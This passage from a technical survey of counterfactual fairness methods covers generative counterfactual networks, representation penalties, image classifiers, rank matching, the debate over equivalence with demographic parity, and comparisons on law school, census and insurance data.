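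The generator receives a person's features and attribute, and outputs two versions of the affected features, one for each attribute value. A second network, the discriminator, receives the real version and the generated counterfactual, and predicts which is real. The generator learns to make the two as hard as possible to tell apart. An additional loss keeps the generator's output for the person's real attribute close to their real features. If training succeeds, the generated features have the same distribution as those of real people in the other group with the same unaffected features.

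A predictor h then trains on all the features, with a penalty on the squared difference between its outputs for the real and generated versions. It does not receive A, because Ma and colleagues hold that A could only make the predictor less fair. Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example is a counterexample, because the regression there is fair only if it includes race. At the university, where preparation is the only feature, an exactly fair h would have to give the same output for any two levels of preparation that are two points apart.

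The guarantee for the generator has several conditions:

- There is a single affected feature, and it takes continuous values.
- For given values of A and the unaffected features, this feature always rises or always falls, smoothly, as its background variable increases.
- Nothing unobserved influences both A and the affected feature once the unaffected features are known.
- Both attribute values occur among people with any given unaffected features.
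- The generator is a smooth function, and training finds the optimum.

Even then, two generators remain possible. One keeps each person's rank within their group, and the other reverses it. For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1, the first gives a counterfactual preparation of 3, and the second gives 1. Both reproduce the other group's distribution exactly, so the discriminator cannot be used to determine which is right.

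Ma and colleagues respond by training ten generators from different starting points and penalising the largest gap that any of them produces. If one of the ten is right, a small penalty means a small true gap. More precisely, for a predictor whose output changes by at most C for each unit of change in the affected feature, and for any one of the generators,

average squared gap ≤ 2 × penalty + 2C² × generator's average squared error

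The paper omits the factors of 2 from this bound and has C instead of C², which is not correct in general, but the conclusion still holds. The predictor is counterfactually fair if the penalty and the error of one generator are both zero.

All ten generators may be wrong, and guarding against two possible pairings can greatly increase the excess risk. In the university example, keeping the ranks pairs an applicant who has U = 1 with their true counterfactual, while reversing the ranks pairs them with someone who has U = −1. A predictor with no gap under either pairing must treat diligent and undiligent applicants alike, even if it receives A. It can do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone, which raises the excess risk from 0.75 to 4.75. A moderate λ would reduce this increase, but it would still penalise the predictor for treating diligent and undiligent applicants differently.

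The two generators nearly agree when the affected feature varies little among people with the same attribute and unaffected features. This is the case in Ma and colleagues' simulations, where the noise variance is only 0.01. The generated features were close to the true counterfactuals, with a normalised squared error between 0.05 and 0.14, on a scale where the real features scored 1. On simulated law school records, GCFN had the best combined score for accuracy and fairness, by up to about 30%. However, the guarantee does not cover the law school simulation, because it has two affected features, and with two or more, infinitely many generators fit the data equally well.

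On real criminal records from Florida, GCFN was slightly more accurate than COMPAS, a commercial score that courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending (67.5% against 66.4%). Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, GCFN classified 35.2% as high risk, compared with 42.0% for COMPAS. The rate of missed reoffenders rose from 26.9% with COMPAS to 30.3% with GCFN. The comparison does not include the same network without the penalty, so some of the difference may come from training a new model on local data.

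### Penalising the distance between representations

The penalty can also act before the final prediction. Many neural networks first convert the features into a representation, a list of numbers Φ(x), and then predict from that list. If a person's real and counterfactual features lead to the same representation, every predictor built on it is fair, as with the mixed representation. A separate team, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, use this idea in a method called CLAIRE. Their penalty is

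λ × average distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′)

Requiring the two representations to match is stricter than requiring equal predictions, since it also penalises differences that the predictor would ignore. However, several later predictors can then use the same representation.

CLAIRE uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers but not their lengths. The lists (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine distance of zero, but a predictor that adds the two numbers in each list gives 2 for the first and 6 for the second. The penalty can therefore be zero even when the predictions differ, which could not happen with squared distance.

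CLAIRE generates counterfactuals with a variational autoencoder and does not require the user to supply a causal model. The encoder receives the features and the outcome, and an extra penalty gives its codes the same distribution in every group. The method then averages 20 decoded counterfactuals for each person. Because the encoder does not receive A, it has the weakness that Grari and colleagues identified in encoders of this kind.

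Another term in the loss, invariant risk minimisation, favours representations that have the same relation to the outcome in every group. It is meant to exclude features that correlate with the outcome without causing it. In a model that predicts salary, one such feature is the kind of car a person drives. Salary influences the choice of car, so a prediction that uses the car also reflects the effect of race on salary.

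On law school records, with race as the protected attribute, CLAIRE had an RMSE of 0.910, compared with 0.896 for linear regression on all variables and 0.929 for a network with a penalty on the prediction gap. On census records, its accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 81.5% for logistic regression on all variables. CLAIRE's real and counterfactual predictions were about as close together as those of the other counterfactually fair methods.

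However, that distance compares whole distributions of predictions, so it can miss changes in individual predictions, as demographic parity can. The accuracy comparison also somewhat favours CLAIRE, because several of its competitors were linear models.

### Fairness for individuals and groups in image classifiers

The counterfactual for a photograph of a person would show the same person with a different sex, and no such photograph can be taken. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, generated these counterfactuals with InstructPix2Pix, which edits a photograph according to a written instruction. They changed visible sex characteristics, such as facial hair and jawline, in two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. The classifiers' task was to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW.

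Five people checked the edited test pictures and rejected most of them, which left 230 for CelebA and 144 for LFW. Five others then judged that the edit had changed the person's apparent sex in over 96% of these and had preserved features such as hair colour in at least 93%. The training pictures did not go through this check.

The penalty was the squared distance between the network's internal outputs for the original and edited photographs. Jung and colleagues chose the weight that gave the fewest changed predictions on separate validation data while keeping at least 98% of the ordinary model's accuracy. The table shows how often the predicted class changed when the person's apparent sex changed. It also shows a measure of group fairness, the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gave a particular answer to photographs with the same true label. All figures are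 percentages or percentage points.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Changed predictions | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 95.5 | 10.3 | 47.1 |
| CelebA, edited copies added | 95.4 | 4.7 | 44.7 |
| CelebA, penalty | 94.1 | 2.5 | 51.0 |
| LFW, ordinary | 90.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| LFW, edited copies added | 90.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| LFW, penalty | 89.8 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The penalty removed three quarters of the changed predictions on CelebA and about half on LFW, and lowered accuracy by little more than one point. The group difference got slightly worse on both datasets. The test sets are so small that one percentage point of changed predictions is only one or two photographs, but these reductions are much larger.

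Jung and colleagues attribute the result to features that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. A beard or jawline does not determine hair length, so the edited photograph keeps the original hair. A classifier that relies on hair length can then make the same prediction for both photographs and still treat men and women differently on average. They prove that for a counterfactually fair classifier, the group difference cannot exceed a limit set by how strongly the classifier responds to such features.

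To test this explanation, the team edited hair length in CelebA photographs. The ordinary model changed its prediction for 15.3% of them and the penalised model for 20.4%. The network can use both sex characteristics and hair length as shortcuts to the answer, and a penalty that blocks one seems to increase its reliance on the other. The same happened with artificial image distortions whose correlation the team could control. As the correlation grew, the penalised model remained counterfactually fair but its group difference increased.

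Their remedy starts from an ordinary model, which depends less on hair length than the penalised one. They average this model's internal outputs for the original and edited photographs, then train a new model to match that average for both photographs. This resembles plug-in blending with equal weights, applied inside the network. Combined with the penalty, the remedy reduced the group difference on CelebA to 13.2 points, with 4.4% of predictions changed and 93.1% accuracy. On LFW, the group difference fell to 1.9 points, with 7.9% of predictions changed and 89.3% accuracy.

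This conflict cannot arise in the university example, because A is independent of the background variables and nothing else causes it. A counterfactually fair predictor therefore has the same distribution of predictions in both groups. The photograph example differs because the protected attribute is a set of visible characteristics that share causes with hair length. Whether hair length should have stayed the same is a modelling decision. If the protected attribute were gender as a social category, hair length would be a descendant of A, because gender norms influence how people wear their hair, and a correct counterfactual photograph would have to change it too.

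## Matching ranks across groups when the counterfactual is uncertain

Plug-in blending does not work when features also depend on chance, because a person then has no single counterfactual. For example, a noisy neighbour might keep a student from finishing their homework, and nobody knows whether the student would still have had a noisy neighbour if they had belonged to the other group. Generali Lince and colleagues developed rank matching for this situation. Like plug-in blending, it requires no retraining.

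### Redrawing chance

In this causal model, a person's features depend on a latent ability, the protected attribute A and chance. Ability takes the place of U and is independent of A. Abduction infers the person's ability from their features and A, which together must be enough to identify it exactly. Action changes A and draws new features at random from those of people in the other group with the same ability, so the counterfactual does not keep the original effect of chance. Prediction then applies the predictor to the new features.

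A person's counterfactual prediction is therefore a distribution, the same as the distribution of predictions for real people of equal ability in the other group. Generali Lince and colleagues also redraw the random factors when A keeps its real value, so they compare this distribution with the one for people of equal ability in the person's own group. Counterfactual fairness then requires the two distributions to match at every ability level, which is demographic parity among people of equal ability.

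Suppose exam-day luck L, again standard normal, affects preparation at the university, so that X = U + L + 2A. Suppose also that attendance records reveal diligence U exactly. Grades still equal X + U + noise. Among applicants with U = 1, the best unconstrained predictions are normal with variance 1 in both groups, but their mean is 2 when A = 0 and 4 when A = 1. A fair predictor must give both groups the same distribution of predictions.

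This requirement is weaker than giving each person the same prediction in both worlds. Suppose the luck that raises an applicant's preparation in one world would lower it by the same amount in the other. Each group's records would look the same as before, and a predictor could still satisfy parity at every level of diligence. But an applicant whose luck helped in one world would get a high prediction there and a low one in the other.

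The difference also appears in a law school test where Generali Lince and colleagues used an autoencoder to generate a single counterfactual for each student. The average gap between the predictions for a student and their counterfactual was 0.136 with the original predictor and 0.148 after rank matching, so the method did not bring the two predictions closer together.

### Ranking people within their group

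Rank matching has three steps:

1. Work out the person's ability from their features and attribute.
2. Find the rank of their prediction among members of their own group with the same ability.
3. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group, and output the average weighted by the group shares.

In symbols, let F be the function that gives the rank of a prediction within group a at ability u, and let Q be the function that gives the prediction at a particular rank r. The fair prediction is

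p(0) Q₀(r | u) + p(1) Q₁(r | u), where r = Fₐ(f(x, a) | u)

An applicant with A = 0, U = 1 and X = 1.5 has a best unconstrained prediction of 2.5, which is half a standard deviation above the mean for their group and diligence. The prediction at the same rank in the other group is 4.5, so the fair prediction is 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 4.5 = 3. Predicting from diligence alone would give 2.5, because it ignores the applicant's good luck. Over all applicants, rank matching has an excess risk of 0.75, compared with 1.75 for diligence alone.

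The method uses ranks because averaging predictions of the same rank gives both groups the same distribution. Suppose two groups of equal size have predictions {1, 3} and {2, 6} at one ability level. The two lower predictions average to 1.5 and the two higher ones to 4.5, so both groups end up with {1.5, 4.5}.

| Method | First group | Second group | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 1, 3 | 2, 6 | 0 |
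| Rank matching | 1.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 4.5 | 1.25 |
| Pairing opposite ranks | 3.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Ability alone | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3.5 |

All three adjustments give both groups the same distribution of predictions, but rank matching changes the predictions least. If the original predictor is the best unconstrained one, the mean squared change equals the excess risk.

The general proof uses optimal transport. For predictions on a single scale, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another preserves the order of the people in it. The remaining choice is which value all groups should share at each rank, and the weighted average minimises the squared changes, just as it does in plug-in blending. With two groups, the excess risk at one ability level is

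p(0) p(1) × average over ranks of (Q₁ − Q₀)²

In the small case, the differences are 1 and 3, so the result is 0.25 × (1 + 9)/2 = 1.25. Generali Lince and colleagues use the same quantity, averaged over ability levels, to measure a predictor's unfairness. The excess risk of the best fair predictor therefore equals the unfairness of the best unconstrained one.

When chance plays no part, people in the same group with the same ability have the same features and so the same prediction. The prediction is then the same at every rank, and the method averages one prediction from each group, as Zhou and colleagues do in plug-in blending. The rank-matching theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that predictions vary continuously within each group at each ability level.

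### Sorting ability into bins

Ability is usually continuous, so few people in a dataset have exactly the same level. Generali Lince and colleagues divide the ability scale into L intervals of equal width and match ranks within each one. In each interval, they randomly split each group in half, using one half to estimate ranks and the other to estimate the prediction at each rank. This calibration needs people's features, attributes and ability, but not their outcomes.

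Increasing the number of intervals, L, reduces the error from mixing people of different ability, which is of order 1/L. But it also leaves fewer people in each interval, so estimates of their ranks are less reliable, with an error of order √(L/n) for n people. The two errors balance when L grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and both are then of order n^(−1/3).

The precise rule for K groups is

L = (8c²n / (K log(2Kn)))^(1/3), rounded down

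where c measures how quickly the distribution of predictions changes with ability. With two groups and c = 1, this gives 7 intervals for 1,000 people and 19 for 20,000.

With this choice, unfairness is at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3), with high probability. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes eight times as many people. The guarantee requires bounded predictions whose distribution changes smoothly with ability. A similar bound applies to the accuracy the procedure loses compared with perfect rank matching of the same predictor.

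Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that no procedure for estimating the best fair predictor can have a worst-case mean squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). This lower bound applies only to accuracy, because a constant prediction has no unfairness. It is set by the hardest problems that meet the assumptions, and typical ones can be easier. In their simulations, measured unfairness fell much faster than the upper bound.

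Matching ranks is harder when one group is small. In a simulation that varied the minority's share of the population, unfairness stayed close to zero until the share fell below about 5%. It then rose sharply because each interval had too few minority members to estimate their ranks.

### A budget for partial fairness

A modeller may want to keep some of the original unfairness in exchange for accuracy. Let α be the fraction that may remain, f\* the best unconstrained predictor and f₀ the rank-matched one. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the most accurate predictor within this budget is a fixed mix of the two:

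√α × f\* + (1 − √α) × f₀

The predictor that keeps a fraction α of the original unfairness has (1 − √α)² times the excess risk of the fair predictor f₀. The square root appears because unfairness is a squared distance, so halving the distance between the groups leaves a quarter of the unfairness. In the small case, α = 0.25 gives {1.25, 3.75} and {1.75, 5.25}, halfway between the original and the fair predictions. Unfairness and excess risk are both 0.3125, a quarter of 1.25. Penalty training has the same trade-off under exact recovery, but here the modeller can choose the remaining unfairness directly instead of searching for a suitable λ.

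In practice, the modeller has to estimate the original predictor's unfairness. The paper gives a rule for choosing α that keeps unfairness within a stated limit with high probability, but the rule is very cautious. Suppose the limit is half the original unfairness and there is so much data that estimation error is negligible. The rule then sets α to 1/16, although 1/2 would meet the limit. This makes the excess risk 56% of the excess risk of full fairness, compared with 9% at α = 1/2. If the limit is smaller than the possible estimation error, the rule applies full rank matching and doesn't guarantee that unfairness will stay within the limit.

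### Results on simulated data and law students

Generali Lince and colleagues compared rank matching with two alternatives. Fair K predicts only from estimated ability. Wasserstein Fair Regression matches ranks across whole groups regardless of ability, so it enforces ordinary demographic parity.

In the simulation, ability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two groups are the same size. The main feature equals luck plus ability in one group and luck minus ability in the other. The outcome equals this feature plus a tiny error. The "group difference" in the table compares the predictions of whole groups, ignoring ability.

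| Predictor | RMSE | RMSE relative to base | Unfairness | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0058 | 1 | 0.330 | 0.243 |
| Fair K | 0.642 | 111 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Demographic parity | 0.495 | 85 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Rank matching | 0.585 | 101 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The error ratios are very large because the base model predicts the outcome almost perfectly. The formula for the error that fairness adds gives a minimum RMSE of about 0.58 for this simulation, so rank matching did almost as well as a fair predictor can. Fair K did worse because it ignored luck, which affects the outcome in the same way in both groups.

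The demographic parity method was the most accurate of the three, but it kept a quarter of the base model's unfairness. High-ability people have high values of the feature in one group and low values in the other. Matching whole groups by rank therefore pairs the most able members of one group with the least able members of the other. The groups get the same distribution of predictions, but greater ability raises a person's prediction in one group and lowers it in the other.

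The law school test used Black and White students from the survey that Kusner and colleagues used, with three estimates of ability. The first came from the causal model behind Fair K, the second from an ordinary variational autoencoder, and the third from an autoencoder with an added penalty that pushes the two groups' codes towards the same distribution. The last two columns show how much of the base model's unfairness and group difference remained.

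| Ability estimate | Method | Increase in RMSE | Unfairness left | Group difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Fair K | 8.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Causal model | Demographic parity | 5.2% | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| Causal model | Rank matching | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Fair K | 0.3% | 35% | 69% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Demographic parity | 2.4% | 1,548% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Rank matching | 0.3% | 29% | 72% |
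| Penalised autoencoder | Fair K | 3.8% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Penalised autoencoder | Demographic parity | 2.4% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Penalised autoencoder | Rank matching | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

With the causal model, rank matching was almost as accurate as the demographic parity method and left less than a tenth as much unfairness. It left 0.8% of the original unfairness, but the measure squares distances, so the distance between the groups at equal ability was still about 9% of what it had been.

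The ordinary autoencoder gave much weaker results. Rank matching left 29% of the unfairness, or 20% in another run, and most of the difference between the groups. The ability estimate contained information about race. Students with the same estimate already had similar predictions in both groups, so the base model's measured unfairness was only 0.0005 and the method had little to correct. It therefore treated differences caused by race as differences in ability. Generali Lince and colleagues describe their method as stable in this setting, but it lost little accuracy mainly because it changed so little.

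The better results with the causal model also call for some caution, because the theory assumes that a student's record reveals ability exactly, while this model gives only a best estimate. According to the paper's appendix, that estimate also uses the student's first-year grade, which is the outcome to be predicted and isn't available when a law school assesses an applicant.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

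Rosenblatt and Witter offer proofs in both directions that the two criteria are basically equivalent. If they are right, most causal modelling for counterfactual fairness is unnecessary.

The first argument starts from a counterfactually fair predictor that uses latent variables independent of A. Changing A does not change the distribution of each person's prediction. Averaging over everyone in a group therefore gives the same distribution of predictions in every group, which is demographic parity.

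The second starts from any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter declare its output to be the latent variable and define a new predictor that returns this variable. The variable is independent of A, and changing A in the new predictor's formula does not change its output, so they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter also tested two simple methods that adjust predictions within whole groups, one by standardising them and the other by matching ranks. On the law school data, these had RMSEs of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for a predictor based on latent knowledge and 0.908 for one based on residuals. The residual method was the most accurate of the four, but its predictions clearly failed a test of demographic parity. They nevertheless say the simple methods outperformed the existing ones in fairness, accuracy and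 efficiency.

Silva accepts the first proof for the special case it covers but rejects the second, because calling a predictor's output a latent variable does not make it the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

His counterexample gives each person two potential scores, one for each value of A. In a simple version, both scores have mean 0 and variance 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A predictor that outputs a person's real score satisfies demographic parity. But for someone with a real score of 1, the counterfactual score is normal with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², so it is certain to equal 1 only if ρ = 1. ρ cannot be estimated from the data, because only one of each person's scores is observed.

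Demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong enough causal assumptions. In the original university example, a linear predictor bX + cA satisfies parity only if c = −2b, in which case it equals b(X − 2A), or bU, and is counterfactually fair. But this result depends on better schools adding the same two points to every applicant's preparation. As Silva points out, a model in which a person's error term differs between the actual and counterfactual worlds can fit the same data, and no experiment could distinguish the two models.

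Even the first direction fails if a predictor uses features correlated with A but not caused by it, such as hair length in the face photographs, and it does not extend to path-dependent fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley example when nothing influences both A and the other variables. Under that condition, a parity test can provide evidence against counterfactual fairness but cannot establish it.

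Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take a third position, that which group criterion matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data arose. If race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one, the criterion is demographic parity. If both the outcome and A affect who enters the dataset, the criterion is equalised odds, which requires parity among people with the same outcome. If the features and A affect who enters, the criterion is calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcome rates in every group. These results assume that A and the outcome do not affect each other and that no causal effects cancel out. The university example violates the first assumption, because better schools raise grades.

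*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the equivalence claim as an established result, despite Silva's reply.

Generali Lince and colleagues restore a link between the criteria, but only at each level of ability. Because ability is independent of A, parity at every level implies parity overall, but not the reverse. The sign-flipped predictor from the university example satisfies parity overall but not among applicants with U = 1. Applying the conditional criterion still requires a causal model that defines ability.

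They describe their result as compatible with Silva's, but it also depends on redrawing the part of a person's record that is treated as chance. If a modeller treated everything in Silva's two scores as chance, the criterion would have no ability level to condition on and would reduce to ordinary demographic parity, which Silva's unfair predictor satisfies. If the modeller treated nothing as chance, the criterion would require identical predictions in both worlds. Treating more of the record as chance therefore weakens the guarantee, and it can lower the minimum excess risk but never raise it.

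## The methods compared on the same data

When U can be recovered exactly and is independent of A, predicting from U, training on the mixed representation and plug-in blending all have the same best possible result, which is the expected outcome given U. If one of the three is more accurate than another in an experiment, the difference must come from the type of model, the amount of data, or errors in estimating U and the counterfactuals.

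### Why three methods share one optimum

Under exact recovery, the output of a fair point predictor is some function of U, h(U). Let mₐ be the expected outcome given a person's U and attribute a, and let m(U) be the expected outcome given U alone, which is p(0)m₀ + p(1)m₁. The prediction error is a sum of three differences:

Y − h(U) = (Y − mₐ) + (mₐ − m(U)) + (m(U) − h(U))

The first difference averages to zero for any given U and A. The second averages to zero for any given U, because A and U are independent. Squaring the sum and averaging over people therefore leaves no cross terms:

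expected squared error = noise + Var(A) × E[(m₁ − m₀)²] + E[(m(U) − h(U))²]

Noise is the variance that remains in the outcome once U and A are known, and the second term is the error added by requiring exact fairness. Both are the same for every fair predictor. Only the third term depends on the method, and each of the three methods can bring it to zero by reproducing m(U), given a flexible enough model and enough data.

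In the noisy simulation by Guldogan and colleagues, the noise and the extra error that fairness requires add up to about 0.81, so no fair predictor can have a lower error. With linear regression, plug-in blending came close at 0.826, as did the mean features at 0.832, while the background variables U alone had an error of 1.112. The best possible linear function of U has an error of about 1.11, so U alone did worse entirely because the model was linear.

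On the law school data, plug-in blending had an error of 0.828, practically the same as the other two methods. The unconstrained model had an error of 0.758 and a gap of 0.723 with respect to race. This gap is the same for every student because the fitted equations are linear. The formula for the error added by counterfactual fairness accounts for the entire increase if about 16% of the students belong to the smaller group.

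Plug-in blending is not always the most accurate method. In the simulated task with ten classes, its accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 58.9% for the other two methods. The starting model in that task was a logistic regression, which cannot represent the cubed terms in the true equations.

The equivalence does not hold for penalty training, which usually leaves a gap. It also fails for the uncertain counterfactuals that Generali Lince and colleagues consider, where rank matching can use information that ability alone leaves out.

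### Census and law school records

Zuo and colleagues compared the mixed representation with prediction from U, a penalty on the gap, and two forms of data augmentation. They used logistic regression on 65,123 census records to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, and linear regression on the law school survey to predict first-year grades. Sex was the protected attribute in both, and the results are averages over five random splits of the data.

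The team fitted two causal models with autoencoders. In the first, a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), all the features depend on a single set of background variables. Education, occupation, working hours and the remaining features also depend on sex, but age, race and native country do not. The second, DCEVAE, splits the background variables into two parts, one for each of these groups of features.

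The first augmentation method, counterfactual augmentation, encodes each person's record and decodes two versions, one for each sex. It trains the predictor on both versions, each with its decoded outcome. Improved counterfactual augmentation keeps the person's real record and adds only the decoded counterfactual. The table shows the results for income.

| Method | Accuracy, DCEVAE | Gap, DCEVAE | Accuracy, CVAE | Gap, CVAE |
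|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 81.65% | 0.229 | 81.36% | 0.234 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 80.53% | 0.185 | 79.46% | 0.172 |
| Improved augmentation | 81.41% | 0.209 | 80.95% | 0.202 |
| Penalty | 79.14% | 0.082 | 78.82% | 0.087 |
| Mixed representation | 79.31% | 0.016 | 79.51% | 0.013 |
| U alone | 78.58% | taken as zero | 75.96% | taken as zero |

The mixed representation had a much smaller gap than the penalty under both causal models. It was also slightly more accurate, although under DCEVAE the difference of 0.17 percentage points was smaller than the variation between runs. Under DCEVAE, the penalty's gap was larger for men (0.098) than for women (0.051), while the mixed representation's gap was similar for both (0.017 for men and 0.015 for women).

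Zuo and colleagues report that the mixed representation lowers accuracy by roughly 2%. But about three quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting that outcome would be right about 76% of the time. The mixed representation loses about two fifths of the unconstrained model's advantage over that baseline. Prediction from U under the CVAE does no better than the baseline, which suggests that the encoder's estimate of U had lost most of the useful information.

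The augmentation methods left most of the gap, probably because they label each decoded counterfactual with the outcome the person would have had if their sex were different. Training on these labels can teach the model the effect of sex on income. Counterfactual risk minimization avoids this by labeling the counterfactual with the person's original outcome.

The results for law students are much closer together. The errors are mean squared errors.

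| Method | Error, DCEVAE | Gap, DCEVAE | Error, CVAE | Gap, CVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.868 | 0.134 | 0.866 | 0.135 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.878 | 0.176 | 0.889 | 0.234 |
| Improved augmentation | 0.869 | 0.146 | 0.868 | 0.161 |
| Penalty | 0.870 | 0.099 | 0.862 | 0.104 |
| Mixed representation | 0.869 | 0.108 | 0.869 | 0.066 |
| U alone | 0.878 | taken as zero | 0.890 | taken as zero |

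Under DCEVAE, the penalty left a slightly smaller gap than the mixed representation (0.0989 against 0.1076), even though only the mixed representation has a proof of exact fairness. The mixed representation reduced the unconstrained model's gap by just a fifth. Both augmentation methods produced larger gaps than the unconstrained model.

Sex has little effect on these predictions, so making them exactly fair should barely raise the error. If the gap of 0.135 is similar for all students, the formula for the added error gives less than 0.005. Prediction from U raised the error by 0.010 under DCEVAE and 0.024 under the CVAE, so most of the increase probably comes from a poor estimate of U.

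The gaps in the two tables are not strictly comparable. Zuo and colleagues trained one autoencoder, whose encoder used the outcome, for the unconstrained model, the penalty and the augmentation methods. They trained another without the outcome for the mixed representation and for U alone, because these two need the encoder at prediction time. The gaps for different methods were therefore probably computed from different counterfactuals.

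The penalty results also depend on a single weight, 0.002, and a larger one might have reduced the gap further. In the simulation with the true equations, Zuo and colleagues used a weight of 0.05. The penalty then had an error of 0.860 and a gap of 0.257, both worse than with U alone. In that simulation, the effect of A on the feature X varies from person to person. A linear model can subtract only a fixed amount for A, so it must ignore X to close the gap completely.

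### Tests with known counterfactuals

Zhou and colleagues simulated their data so that they would know the true counterfactuals. They set up two regression tasks and two classification tasks, and gave every method these counterfactuals and the true U. In the regression tasks, X = U + A, and the outcome is either X + U + noise or X³ + U + noise.

The main predictor used nearest neighbours, which averages the outcomes of the most similar people in the training data. U alone, the mixed representation and plug-in blending all had a gap of zero. Plug-in blending had the lowest error of the three, both with this predictor and with small neural networks. The results were published as graphs without error bars.

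Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their theorem that plug-in blending is optimal, but the other two methods have the same optimum, so the theorem does not explain why plug-in blending did better. A likely reason is that its nearest-neighbour averages are less noisy. Suppose the groups are equally large and the predictor averages five neighbours, the default in the software the team used. In the linear task, the noise has a variance of 1 and the two groups' expected outcomes differ by 1. A predictor that uses U alone averages five people with nearly the same U from both groups. Their outcomes have a variance of 1.25, so their average has a variance of 0.25. Plug-in blending averages five neighbours from each group separately and combines the two averages, which gives a variance of 0.1. In the cubic task, where the groups differ much more, the same calculation gives about 2.35 for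 U alone and 0.1 for plug-in blending. This advantage would shrink with more data and more neighbours.

A second test used artificial law students, with sex as the protected attribute. Zhou and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the real records and used it to generate students whose counterfactuals they knew. The methods had to estimate their own counterfactuals, and the known ones were used only to measure the gap. This measure is stricter than Zuo and colleagues' because a method's errors in generating counterfactuals do not affect the counterfactuals used to test it.

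Plug-in blending, with a starting model trained on counterfactual copies, had a lower error and a smaller gap than predicting from U alone or from the mixed representation. Blending a model trained without these copies gave worse results. A similar test with artificial census records showed the same pattern. These tests are somewhat easier than real applications because an autoencoder generated the student data with U independent of A, and the methods estimated counterfactuals with the same general kind of autoencoder.

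Comparing single results is difficult when one method has the lower error and another the smaller gap. This happened with the penalty and the mixed representation for law students under the CVAE. Zhou and colleagues dealt with the problem by mixing each fair predictor with the unconstrained one:

λ × fair prediction + (1 − λ) × unconstrained prediction

Varying λ from 0 to 1 gives a curve of error against gap for each method. If the fair predictor is exactly fair and optimal, the curve under squared loss shows the same trade-off as penalty training with exact counterfactuals.

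On the artificial law students, plug-in blending with the extra training had the lowest error at any given gap. Zhou and colleagues did not include a penalty method in these tests, so the results do not show whether plug-in blending would also beat a well-tuned penalty.

### Car insurance premiums

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) compares several ways to remove the influence of gender from an insurer's predictions of customers' claim costs, using two sets of French motor insurance records. The table shows results for boosted trees on the larger set, which has 100,000 policies.

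| Pricing model | RMSE | Counterfactual measure |
|---|---|---|
| All features and gender | 459.1 | −20.0 |
| Gender omitted | 462.4 | 1.1 |
| Residuals after regressing features on gender | 465.8 | −6.2 |
| Average over gender, features fixed | 461.3 | 1.3 |
| Rank matching across whole groups | 461.3 | 4.8 |
| Adjusted claims | 462.9 | 0.1 |

The adjusted-claims model changes the training outcomes by replacing each customer's claim with the mean of that claim and a weighted average of claims by similar customers of the other gender. Removing the influence of gender raised the error of these models by at most 1.5%.

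For the last column, Boonen and colleagues sort customers into small sets with similar features, subtract the men's average predicted premium from the women's within each set, and take the median. Unlike the prediction gap, this measures the effect of gender with the other features held fixed, so a model that merely omits gender scores close to zero. A median near zero can also hide large differences in opposite directions, but they also examined the full distribution of differences and found that it was narrowest for the adjusted-claims model.

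At the university, this measure would rank an unfair predictor above the best fair one. Two applicants with preparation of 1, one from each group, have diligence of 1 and −1. The best fair predictor, 2U + 0.5, gives them 2.5 and −1.5, a difference of −4. The line fitted to preparation alone gives both the same prediction, so its measured difference is zero, although its true gap is 3.14.

The same problem may explain the poor score for residuals, the model in the table that most resembles prediction from U. Boonen and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and point out that customers with similar original features can have different residuals. But a counterfactually fair predictor should treat such customers differently if gender influenced their features.

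The study also includes a neural network that penalises the squared difference between real and counterfactual predictions. Its error fell between those of the boosted trees and a simpler statistical model, and its counterfactual measure was close to zero. Boonen and colleagues then searched for combinations of two of the pricing models that balanced accuracy against three kinds of fairness. With boosted trees, the search repeatedly produced a model with very poor accuracy and near-perfect fairness scores. They believe this model gave every customer the same premium.

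### Fair sets of possible outcomes

Conformal prediction shows how uncertain a prediction is by replacing the single predicted number with a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It starts from a trained predictor f and a separate calibration sample. Each person in the sample gets a score, for example |f(x, a) − y|, which measures how badly the outcome y fits the prediction. The method then finds a threshold such that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. A new person's set contains every outcome whose score is at or below that threshold. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, only that the order of the people, including the new person, carries no information.

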